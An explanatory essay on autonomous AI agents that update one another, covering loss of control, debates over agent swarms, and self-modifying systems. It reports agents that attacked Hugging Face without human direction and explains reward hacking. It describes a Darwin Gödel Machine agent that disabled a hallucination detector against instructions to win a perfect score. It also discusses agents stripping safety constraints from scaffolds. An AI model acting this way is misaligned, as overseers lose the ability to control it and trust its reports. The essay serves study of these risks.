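# Autonomous AI agents that update one another: loss of control or a way to solve major problems?

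## What does it mean for AI agents to update one another, and what would losing control be?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Companies now run agents in groups, some with thousands of members, and these agents can change one another. One agent may leave notes that the rest follow, rewrite another's instructions, or produce examples that a developer uses to train the next model. These are all forms of mutual updating, in which one agent makes a lasting change to another's knowledge, construction or behaviour.

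Some people expect humans to lose control of AI through agents that update one another, while others see such agents as a way to solve problems that people could not solve alone. Each side can cite a 2026 event at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. About 1,200 agents cooperated without permission, and most of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 10,000 agents, working with permission, resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

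*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of machines that improve machines partly to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1966 that machines might one day design more capable successors. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement when each generation builds the next. An early program in this line, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO of the 1980s, altered its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who read the output and threw out the rules that led nowhere. Much of the present argument is about whether anyone still reviews and rejects changes in this way.

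### From a model to an agent

Two coding agents might work on the same program, such as a booking system for a ferry company. One writes the code and the other tests it. Both may be running copies of the same model.

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a request and some existing code, into an output, such as more code. It contains layers of small processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights, rather than a programmer writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Post-training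 then adapts the model to particular kinds of work.

Reinforcement learning is a post-training method that uses rewards to change a model's behavior. To improve a coding model, a developer gives it a programming task, runs its code against a set of tests, and uses the score as the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring output more likely. But code can score well without doing the task properly. If the tests for a program that handles ferry sailings check five dates, code that merely stores the right answers for those dates will pass, and training will reinforce whatever produced it. Getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

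Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The ferry company's agents do not alter them by working, and a model on its own keeps nothing from one task to the next. What turns it into an agent is the scaffold, the code, prompts and tools around it (some engineers say "harness"). Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. They then divide the scaffold into four parts, Σ = (p, m, T, g):

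- p, the prompts or standing instructions
- m, the memory, with its rules for storing and finding things
- T, the tools, such as a program that runs tests
- g, the control logic, which decides what runs when and can include safety constraints

The temporary state X is separate from the pair. It includes the current plan, the recent messages, and the error that has just appeared on the screen. X can strongly influence what an agent does, but it usually disappears when the task ends. If the testing agent discovers that the booking system breaks on the night the clocks change, that discovery is held in X. Unless something transfers it to the scaffold or the weights, the agent will have to rediscover the problem next week.

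### The five channels

Ren and colleagues deal mostly with agents that change themselves. In their scheme, an agent's work produces a signal (an outcome, a critique, a proposed edit), and an update rule turns that signal into a new θ or a new Σ. Mutual updating differs only in that the signal from one agent's work changes another agent's θ or Σ. The change can reach the other agent by five routes.

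| Channel | What changes | How long the change lasts | Who can inspect it | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The text the receiving agent works from, and so its next steps | Until the task ends, unless the agent saves the content | Anyone with access to the logs, provided that the agents use a channel with logs | Correct the message or restart the task |
| Shared memory or skills | Notes and routines that several agents load | Across tasks, until someone edits or deletes the entry | Anyone who can open the store, though it may be too large to read in full | Delete the entry or restore an older version, then look for copies |
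| Scaffold code | Instructions, tools, permissions and control logic | Until the next edit | Engineers who can read the code and its history of changes | Restore an older version from a place the agents cannot alter |
| Training data | The examples from which a later model learns | As long as the data stay in use; the effect persists in every model trained on them | Developers who hold the data, though they may not foresee what a model will learn from them | Remove the examples and retrain from weights saved earlier |
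| Weights or successor models | The numbers that determine behaviour on every task | Until developers retrain or retire the model; copies may survive | People with access can test the model, but the numbers reveal little to a reader | Return to saved weights and withdraw all copies |

Messages are the borderline case, because a message is an update in the full sense only if the receiving agent retains its content after the task. The table includes them because longer-lasting changes often begin with a message.

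The clock-change bug could pass through every row. The testing agent reports it to the writing agent, then saves a note or a routine for checking dates in a shared file. Ren and colleagues call such a stored routine a skill, and they point out that some skills work like an installer, where an agent runs the skill once, the change stays, and other agents can run it later. Next, the testing agent edits the writing agent's standing instructions so that every new date function includes the check. Months later, a developer gathers records of the repaired code and trains a new model on them. In the last row, the agents themselves choose the data, start the training run and replace the old model with the new one.

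Developers already routinely use the training-data channel in distillation, where they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used reasoning generated by its model R1 to fine-tune another model, V3, reportedly for about $10,000. That figure excludes pre-training, but it shows how cheaply developers can transfer one model's behavior to another once both exist.

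Changes further down the table tend to last longer and be harder to inspect. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slow, expensive and stable, with effects on everything the model does. A person can compare two versions of a script line by line, but would learn little from comparing two sets of weights that way. Bengio and colleagues note that even developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour or foresee how it will fail. Developers find out what a weight change did mainly by testing the model, so they may miss effects they did not test for.

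The rows are not ranked by danger, though. A wrong note in a memory that thousands of agents load can do more harm in an hour than a bad training run whose model nobody deploys. Restoring an old version also repairs only the agent itself. The ferry company's customers still hold tickets for the wrong day, and any other agent that copied the note still has it.

A second agent is not always an effective check on the first, either. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can spread and grow as agents interact, and that agents with the same underlying model may fail in the same way. If the ferry company's two agents share their weights, the testing agent may overlook the mistakes the writing agent tends to make. Evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited when their report came out in February 2026.

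### What "fully autonomous" adds

An agent can be very capable and have little autonomy, or the reverse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, describes capability as how well an agent performs on tests and autonomy as how far it acts without its user's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can therefore choose a level of autonomy whatever the model's abilities. Their five levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level of autonomy, observer. In their scheme the user can be a human or another AI, so an agent that needs approval for every step may get all its approvals from a second agent. An organisation that reports "approval required" has therefore not said whether a person is involved.

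Definitions of full autonomy differ over whether a human can still step in. The scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has one level for continuous full autonomy that a human can override and a higher one for full autonomy in all conditions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses the term for systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", and contrasts them with semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. A more modest definition is useful for discussing agents that update one another. Under this definition, a fully autonomous agent can choose and carry out steps, including changes to agents, without human approval. People may still be able to stop such an agent afterwards, so full autonomy in this sense does not by itself put the agent beyond control.

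Whether fully autonomous agents already exist depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* describes them as not yet in operation, which may be right on the stricter scales. Yet *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that no human directed the individual steps of the Hugging Face attack. Agents can evidently do a great deal without human approval before they count as fully autonomous on any scale.

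Autonomy in doing a task also differs from autonomy in changing the agents that do it. Suppose the ferry company lets its two agents work all night without asking anyone. By morning they may have written bad code, but an engineer can find the fault in the program, and the agents are still the ones the company tested. Now suppose the testing agent may also rewrite the writing agent's scaffold. An error there will affect the ferry program and every later job, and the company's tests were of a version of the agent that no longer exists. Because the scaffold's control logic can hold safety constraints, permission to improve the scaffold may also include permission to remove those constraints, unless someone has put them where neither agent can reach them.

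In the reverse arrangement, agents could freely propose changes to one another, but a person would approve each change before it took effect. The agents would then update one another extensively with little autonomy over the process. The person might not be able to keep up with the proposals.

### What would count as losing control

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. They define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A stolen model that the thief directs does not meet this definition, because the thief controls it. Agents that escape their limits do not meet it either if engineers shut them down within days at modest cost.

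The report focuses on active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human efforts to direct them. It distinguishes this from a passive form, where people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control. Approving every change without reading it would be a small step in that direction for an engineer.

The active form of losing control would require three things, the first of which is sufficient capability. The report's list includes planning and acting over long periods, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading oversight, persuading others and making copies that keep running. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough.

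The systems must also have a propensity to use these capabilities against human control. Someone might instruct them to, but Bengio and colleagues consider misalignment the more common concern, meaning a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. It can arise because the stated goal was a poor stand-in for the real one, as with the five sailing dates, or because a model learns the wrong goal from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

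The last condition is that the deployment environment gives the systems an opportunity. According to the report, this depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent computers and run code has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but well below the level that loss of control would require. Events that summer made this judgement look dated. In September the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs issued *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), in which he stated that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel also used a looser definition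 of loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition does not require the loss to be costly or permanent, so a failure lasting some days could qualify.

That difference explains some of the confusion over the Hugging Face incident. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real-world loss-of-control scenario and that its immediate consequences were limited. Under the stricter definition, it was a contained incident because people stopped the activity. That definition is better for comparing long-run outcomes because it reserves "loss of control" for situations that people could not easily put right. But containing one incident is little evidence that people could contain the next, as the UN panel noted while declining to estimate how likely severe loss of control is.

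Loss of control should be distinguished from ordinary malfunctions and from deliberate misuse. If the ferry company's testing agent saves a wrong rule about dates and the writing agent follows it, that is a malfunction, meaning that the system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, but nearly all malfunctions are ordinary ones that somebody notices and fixes. If an employee orders the agents to copy passengers' card details, that is deliberate misuse. The agents are still under control, but the wrong person controls them. These categories can overlap. A malicious instruction might start agents that their user later cannot stop, and an ordinary error might spread through a shared memory until it becomes very expensive to repair.

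Mutual updating can affect all three of the report's conditions. Shared skills can spread a capability from one agent to thousands, training data and weights can pass on a propensity, and an edit to a scaffold can widen an agent's permissions. Corrections and useful discoveries can spread by the same routes. When does mutual updating lead to loss of control, and when does it help people solve problems they could not solve alone?

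## Why do some people see a hazard and others a tool?

Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described the hazard and the benefit as two possible results of one decision. He told *The Guardian* in December 2025 that people would soon have to decide whether to let powerful AI systems train other AI systems. He said this could set off a beneficial "intelligence explosion" or be the moment when humans lost control. In *Risky Business*, Futurism's article about the interview, Kaplan calls this "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do". He wondered whether people would know what the AIs were doing once no human was involved, but he was optimistic that people could keep AIs aligned with human interests.

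Kaplan was talking about training successor models, but people now argue in much the same way about agents that exchange messages or rewrite one another's code. Few deny that such agents could help solve major problems and could also escape human control. They disagree about how groups of agents behave, how well people can monitor them, and what would be lost by waiting.

### The case for a hazard

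The argument that such groups are a hazard rests on four premises:

1. People cannot check what agents do as fast as agents do it.
2. Faults in one agent spread to others.
3. Agents that behave safely on their own can form a group that does not.
4. Competition punishes a company that holds back.

The conclusion is that people should forbid or tightly limit large autonomous groups of AI agents, because sooner or later one will do serious harm that nobody can stop in time. Writers supply different premises, and not all of them go as far as this conclusion.

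Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues made the argument about oversight in February 2025, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. Mitchell's group grades autonomy by how much of a program the model controls, rather than by the user's role, as Feng and colleagues do. The ferry company examples below are illustrations.

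| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Example at the ferry company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the flow of the program | Everything | Summarises a complaint for a clerk |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | How each path works | Sends a complaint to refunds or to timetables |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the details it receives | What functions run | Looks up a booking with search terms it chose |
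| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | What functions exist | Keeps searching until a stranded passenger has a seat |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing, in the paper's scheme | Writes and runs its own rebooking program |

People give up some control at every level of agent autonomy, but Mitchell and colleagues object most to the last, where an agent can write and run new code. Such an agent can create a security breach that its developers never foresaw. At lower levels, developers control the code that an agent can reach, so they can, for instance, block all communication with outsiders.

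Mitchell and colleagues reviewed existing accounts of agents rather than running an experiment. They collected descriptions from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, and judged how each changed as autonomy rose. They concluded that some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, increased with autonomy, but so did the risks to safety, security and privacy. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error.

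Mitchell and colleagues place an agent at the top level of this scale only if it writes and runs code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". That condition excludes agents in sealed test environments. Without it, any coding agent that writes and runs a script would now seem to qualify, even if an engineer reads the script afterwards. Their objection therefore applies only where the constraints fail, and an engineer may not know in advance where that will be.

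In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of autonomy and argue against building the highest, AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments and answer six counterarguments, while acknowledging that autonomous AI has many benefits. By their definition, agents that people had told to solve a mathematical problem would not be fully autonomous, however much code they wrote. A company could therefore respect this prohibition and still violate Mitchell's.

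The most restrictive proposal comes from Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book about agents and does not oppose them in general. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) calls for governments to outlaw large groups of agents, popularly known as "swarms". He thinks a human has to be able to follow what agents are doing, and that this is possible with perhaps fewer than ten. He offers no measurement to support that figure, but the incident he discusses shows how hard it is to follow a large group. By his account, the agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged 70,000 messages and files. Spending a minute on each would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks.

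The natural reply is that agents should monitor other agents. Davenport points out that researchers at Google DeepMind are counting on this but admit that how to do it is an important unsolved problem. He would instead keep groups small enough for humans to monitor. His ban would also have covered the 10,000 agents that resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, an accomplishment he calls impressive.

Even rare faults can make oversight harder if they spread. If an agent gets each step right 99 times out of 100, and its errors are independent, a job of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Mitchell and colleagues warn of cascades of this kind within a single agent. When agents update one another, an error can also spread from one agent to others, though corrections can spread the same way. This makes oversight harder only where faults spread faster than corrections,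 but faults have a head start because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can correct it.

Problems could arise even if no agent has a fault. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on. The ten make a catch while the rest have empty holds, so fewer may turn back at the next warning. If a fifth of the captains still heeding the warnings stopped doing so after each empty trip, only 46 boats would turn back at the fourth warning, even though nobody had persuaded any captain that whales do not matter.

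In that story, some captains ignore the rules from the start, but Bariach and Law argue that agents that are each aligned may still not be aligned as a group. At the ferry company, one agent might have instructions to save full booking records in a shared folder so that engineers can trace errors, and another to publish the folder's contents as help pages. Both follow their instructions, so testing either one alone would find nothing wrong, but together they put passengers' details on the internet.

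Bariach and Law compare the position of today's agents to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people with no common power over them live in distrust. Among people, law and reputation make restraint easier, but agents have no equivalent yet. Bariach and Law recommend investing as seriously in the rules and incentives around agents as in the agents themselves. This conclusion is much milder than Davenport's and is compatible with very large groups of agents.

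Companies would have to accept such rules, but competition discourages them from doing so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, every laboratory would rather have all of them slow down than have all of them race, yet each gains by racing whatever the others do. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his warning within a week of OpenAI's release of a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

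One fact in the same article counts somewhat against the premise. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models, the most advanced ones. A company can evidently hold back partly and for a while right after a serious scare, but it is less clear that one would do so before anything had gone wrong.

### The case for a tool

People who see groups of agents as a tool also rely on four premises:

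1. Some problems are too large for one person or one agent, but many agents can search for a solution at once.
2. When agents keep discoveries and pass them on, the others can build on them.
3. Delay has victims, such as patients who die before a cure exists.
4. Agents can help with the research that makes AI safe.

They conclude that people should build such groups and direct them at problems worth solving.

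A group's chance of solving a problem can depend on whether its agents share discoveries as well as on how many agents there are. Suppose a problem requires three insights, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each. A lone agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding all three. If 10,000 agents never communicate, the chance that any one of them finds all three is still only about one in 100,000. If they share what they find, the group is almost certain to get the first insight, and all 10,000 can then work on the second, and then the third. Their chance of finding all three is above 99.9 per cent.

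Real groups will do worse than this. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so their attempts are not independent. The agents must also recognise a true insight when one of them finds it. In mathematics, a program can check each line of a proof written in a formal language, whereas a false lead in medicine may look promising for years. The argument is therefore much stronger for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and reliably.

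The same reasoning applies to harmful problems. The calculation in the previous example is the same whether the three insights help agents prove a theorem or break into another company's computers. According to Baronchelli's *AI: the swarm is here*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a commander who understood the whole operation. They had a shared message board, which kept each agent's useful discoveries available to the others. Advocates want a research group to share discoveries in the same way.

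The argument from delay appears most prominently in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, a two-year pause would lead to a great many preventable deaths. Mitchell and colleagues report other advocates' claims that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, could help with climate change and hunger, but they argue that people should keep some control over such a system even if they build it.

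Delaying AI could mean that a cure arrives late, but it could also lower the chance of a lasting loss of control. Let D be the number of lives lost because of the delay, L the number that would be lost if AI escaped control for good, and r the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of that happening. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if r × L is greater than D. If D is 200,000 and L is 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 40,000.

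Nobody knows the true values of the numbers behind this apparently strong case for caution. Loss of control might cause far fewer deaths than assumed here, and a delay might cause far more. r could also be close to zero if rivals carried on, or if nobody used the extra time to make AI safer. And some of the delay in medicine has nothing to do with AI, since a new drug needs trials in patients however quickly agents find it.

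Advocates can reply that agents would also help to lower the risk. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at large scale. The plan is appealing if human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up with the systems they study. But people would have to judge the automated researcher's work before they had the methods it was supposed to provide. They may manage this for narrow, measurable problems, but it is much harder to see how they would check a claim that a new model has no hidden goals.

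### What the AI companies' employees asked for

In July 2026 more than a thousand people inside the AI industry signed a statement that draws on both arguments. *Pacing the Frontier*, a short text for employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July, warns of a "real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It also says that society may need the option to buy time if it is to realise AI's potential. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that reproduces the text, the signatories therefore want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

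The number of signatories grew quickly. A copy saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher total the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, as did Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

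The signatories asked for the ability to brake if necessary, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains, but not for a stop or a pause. They set no speed limit, named no event that would trigger a slowdown and proposed no rule about groups of agents. Anthropic had gone further in June, when it favoured a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

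The Decoder also notes that the signatories disagree. Someone who expects agents to cure diseases could sign the statement as a precaution, and someone who wants a halt could sign it as a first step. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a person wants autonomous agents banned. It is better evidence that people inside the companies believe the hazard argument's claim about competition, because that claim is explicit in the statement.

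Critics suspected other motives. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists charges of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture (established companies shaping the rules to suit themselves). Critics also complained that the industry had asked Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop on their own. The newsletter grants that all these criticisms have merit.

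A warning from a company with a commercial motive may still be true, but the motive is a reason to look for evidence from outside the companies. The belief that they are in a prisoner's dilemma is also convenient for companies that want to continue. Executives can call their own work dangerous, carry on with it, and blame their rivals, although they may be right about those rivals.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

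Some sceptics accept that agents can do harm but object to how others describe it. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) hold that AIs "still pose risks" but reject the word "rogue", which suggests an agent with a will of its own that has turned against its makers. Baronchelli writes of the Hugging Face attack: "This was not an awakening. It was coordination." On his account, the agents needed an objective, useful capabilities, an environment with openings and a way to pass information. People can change all of these, and a story about rebellious machines draws attention away from whoever was responsible for them.

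Others compare agents to human groups. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, proposes that rogue agents may be forming tribes instead of swarms, and that this is a new threat to governance. This comparison may suggest useful things to test, such as whether agents favour members of their own group, but it is not evidence that agents feel loyalty.

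The sceptics are right about the word, but the argument that these agents are a hazard doesn't depend on it. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control by whether people can regain influence over a system, and people could be unable to do so even if the system had no will. The sceptics' objection is stronger against people who infer from one alarming incident that agents want to escape.

### What 272 experts thought in 2025

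*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much wider group than executives and essayists, who are a poor sample of informed opinion. It covered 272 experts from 37 countries, most of them at universities and other research organisations. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

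The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

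One of the 24 categories was "multi-agent risks". It covered conflict and collusion between agents, along with cascading failures and new security weaknesses that arise from how a system of agents is built. The top five risks for severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them, nor among the five that experts chose most often when Saeri and colleagues asked each of them for three top concerns. But the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for all 24 risks, even with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

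The categories make it hard to tell whether experts consider groups of agents a lesser problem. An expert who feared that cooperating agents would attack a power grid might have counted that under cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities or misalignment. One participant described multi-agent systems as more of a "catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk, and thought that transparency and controls on deployed systems could address much of the danger. Another expected people to "lose track/control" of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off. A third worried more about many capable systems working together than about the sudden rise of one very powerful AI. These participants could have given similar numbers for different reasons, or different numbers while expecting the same events.

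The experts disagreed about what to worry about most. When they each picked three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8 per cent of the selections. On severity, they differed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. Some disagreements were not about facts. For example, people's views on whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm by interacting agents depend on how far back in the chain of causes they think blame should go.

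The experts evidently thought the competitive race could be slowed, which weakens one premise of the hazard argument. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6 per cent under business as usual, but at 7 per cent with pragmatic efforts. One suggested that AI developers could form a mutual insurance company and police one another through it. Several, however, blamed the race for other risks.

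The percentages deserve some caution. Experts on AI risk are not trained forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Only nine participants worked at frontier AI companies. The last round ended months before the Hugging Face attack and the Navier-Stokes result, so the study cannot show how those events changed experts' minds.

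### Which premises conflict?

Most of the premises on the two sides can be true together. Discoveries and faults can spread through the same shared notes, so a group's success on a hard problem does not prove that its faults would have stayed where they started. The example of the fishing boats is also consistent with the arithmetic of search, since a group may solve problems very well and still do things that none of its members would do alone. Competition is compatible with everything in the case for a tool, since a company that believes its agents will cure diseases has one more reason to hurry.

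The main disagreement is over whether agents can reliably check one another's work. If they cannot, and people cannot keep up with them, then giving safety research to agents adds to the work that nobody has checked. If agents can do the checking, Davenport's limit of about ten loses most of its justification. Researchers can test this by planting known faults in a group's work and counting how many the monitoring agents report. The agents must have no way to alter the test or learn the answers in advance.

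The disagreement over delay is harder to settle by experiment because it involves values as well as probabilities. Two people could accept the same estimates and still disagree about how much risk to impose on everyone to help patients who are ill now.

Both sides also tend not to ask whether the benefits require agents to act, and to change one another, without human approval. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit that does. If they are right, large groups of agents could share discoveries freely while a person approves each lasting change to an agent's code or weights. Advocates who think approval would slow the work too much need to show how much it would slow it, and what people would gain by giving it up.

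## How do agents rewrite one another's code, and what do they gain?

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the strictest rule for a program that changes itself. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will serve its goal better than leaving the code alone. Later systems replaced proof with testing because nobody can prove this about an agent built on an AI model. A new tool may help the agent in one setting and confuse it in another, and the practical way to find out is to try it.

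Testing allows far more changes than proof does, including some that only look like improvements. A test covers only the tasks in it, while a valid proof covers the machine's whole expected future, as far as the proof's axioms describe it. What agents gain by rewriting one another therefore depends heavily on the test and on whether they can tamper with it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system in which coding agents produce modified copies of themselves. Only the scaffold changes, while the weights of the underlying model stay as they are. Each round of the main experiment had five steps:

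1. The system keeps an archive of agents. At first it holds one simple agent with two tools, for running commands and for editing files.
2. The system draws a parent from the archive at random. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to come up, but every agent has some chance.
3. A model reads the parent's code and a record of its work on a benchmark task, then proposes one improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
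4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in all.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the others, which were about half of those it produced.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agents solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software. On the full version of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The model was the same before and after, so the gain came from the scaffold. Successful changes included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task and using a second model to pick the best. The scores are now out of date, since newer models have long overtaken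 those the agents ran on.

Some of the gain came from fitting the agent to particular tasks. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, well above its score on the full set. The benefit also differed between benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues ran the finished scaffolds with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The new scaffold raised that model's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, but only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent on Polyglot.

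The system reached only 23.0 per cent on SWE-bench when it kept no archive and always modified its latest working agent. When it kept the archive but had the original agent make every modification, it reached 39.0 per cent. Letting improved agents do the modifying, which makes the process recursive, added the remaining 11 points, for a total of 50 per cent. Keeping weaker agents helped because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

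### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the model itself. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes made up results for tools it had not run. For example, it might report that all tests had passed when none had been run. The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds and scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this.

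One agent legitimately reached 1.67 by improving its records of tool use and adding a filter for fabricated results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had disabled something the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave that alone, so the fault remained but the detector no longer registered it.

The researchers had already hidden the detector's code while the agents were modifying themselves, and had found that gaming was more frequent without this precaution. But this was not enough, because the detector worked from records that the agents' own code produced. An outside check, meaning a test that the agents being tested cannot alter, needs both its evidence and its scoring code to be out of their reach. People caught this case by reading the change, and they had only two modifications to look through.

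### Hyperagents: editing the editor

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change one central part of it, the prompt people had written to tell a model how to look for improvements. The system also relied on coding being both the task and the means of improvement. An agent that gets better at fixing software will probably get better at fixing its own, but getting better at judging a ferry company's refund claims will not make an agent a better programmer.

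Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that fixed step in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single editable program that combines a task agent, which does the job, such as judging claims, with a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including its own code. The meta agent's first instruction was little more than "Modify any part of the codebase".

The archive works much as before, and Zhang and colleagues give the exact rule for choosing a parent. Let α be an agent's score, n the number of its working offspring, and m the average score of the three best agents in the archive. Then:

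- s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))), which is near 1 for agents well above m and near 0 for agents well below it
- w = s / (1 + n), which lowers the weight of agents that already have offspring
- an agent's chance of selection is its w divided by the sum of every agent's w

Suppose the ferry company runs this system on refund claims, and an agent's score is the share of claims it decides the same way as an experienced clerk. Agent A came first. It produced B, and B produced C and D. The scores are invented. The three highest scores average 0.50, so m = 0.50.

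| Agent | Score α | Offspring n | s | w | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 1% |
| B | 0.60 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 24% |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 49% |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 26% |

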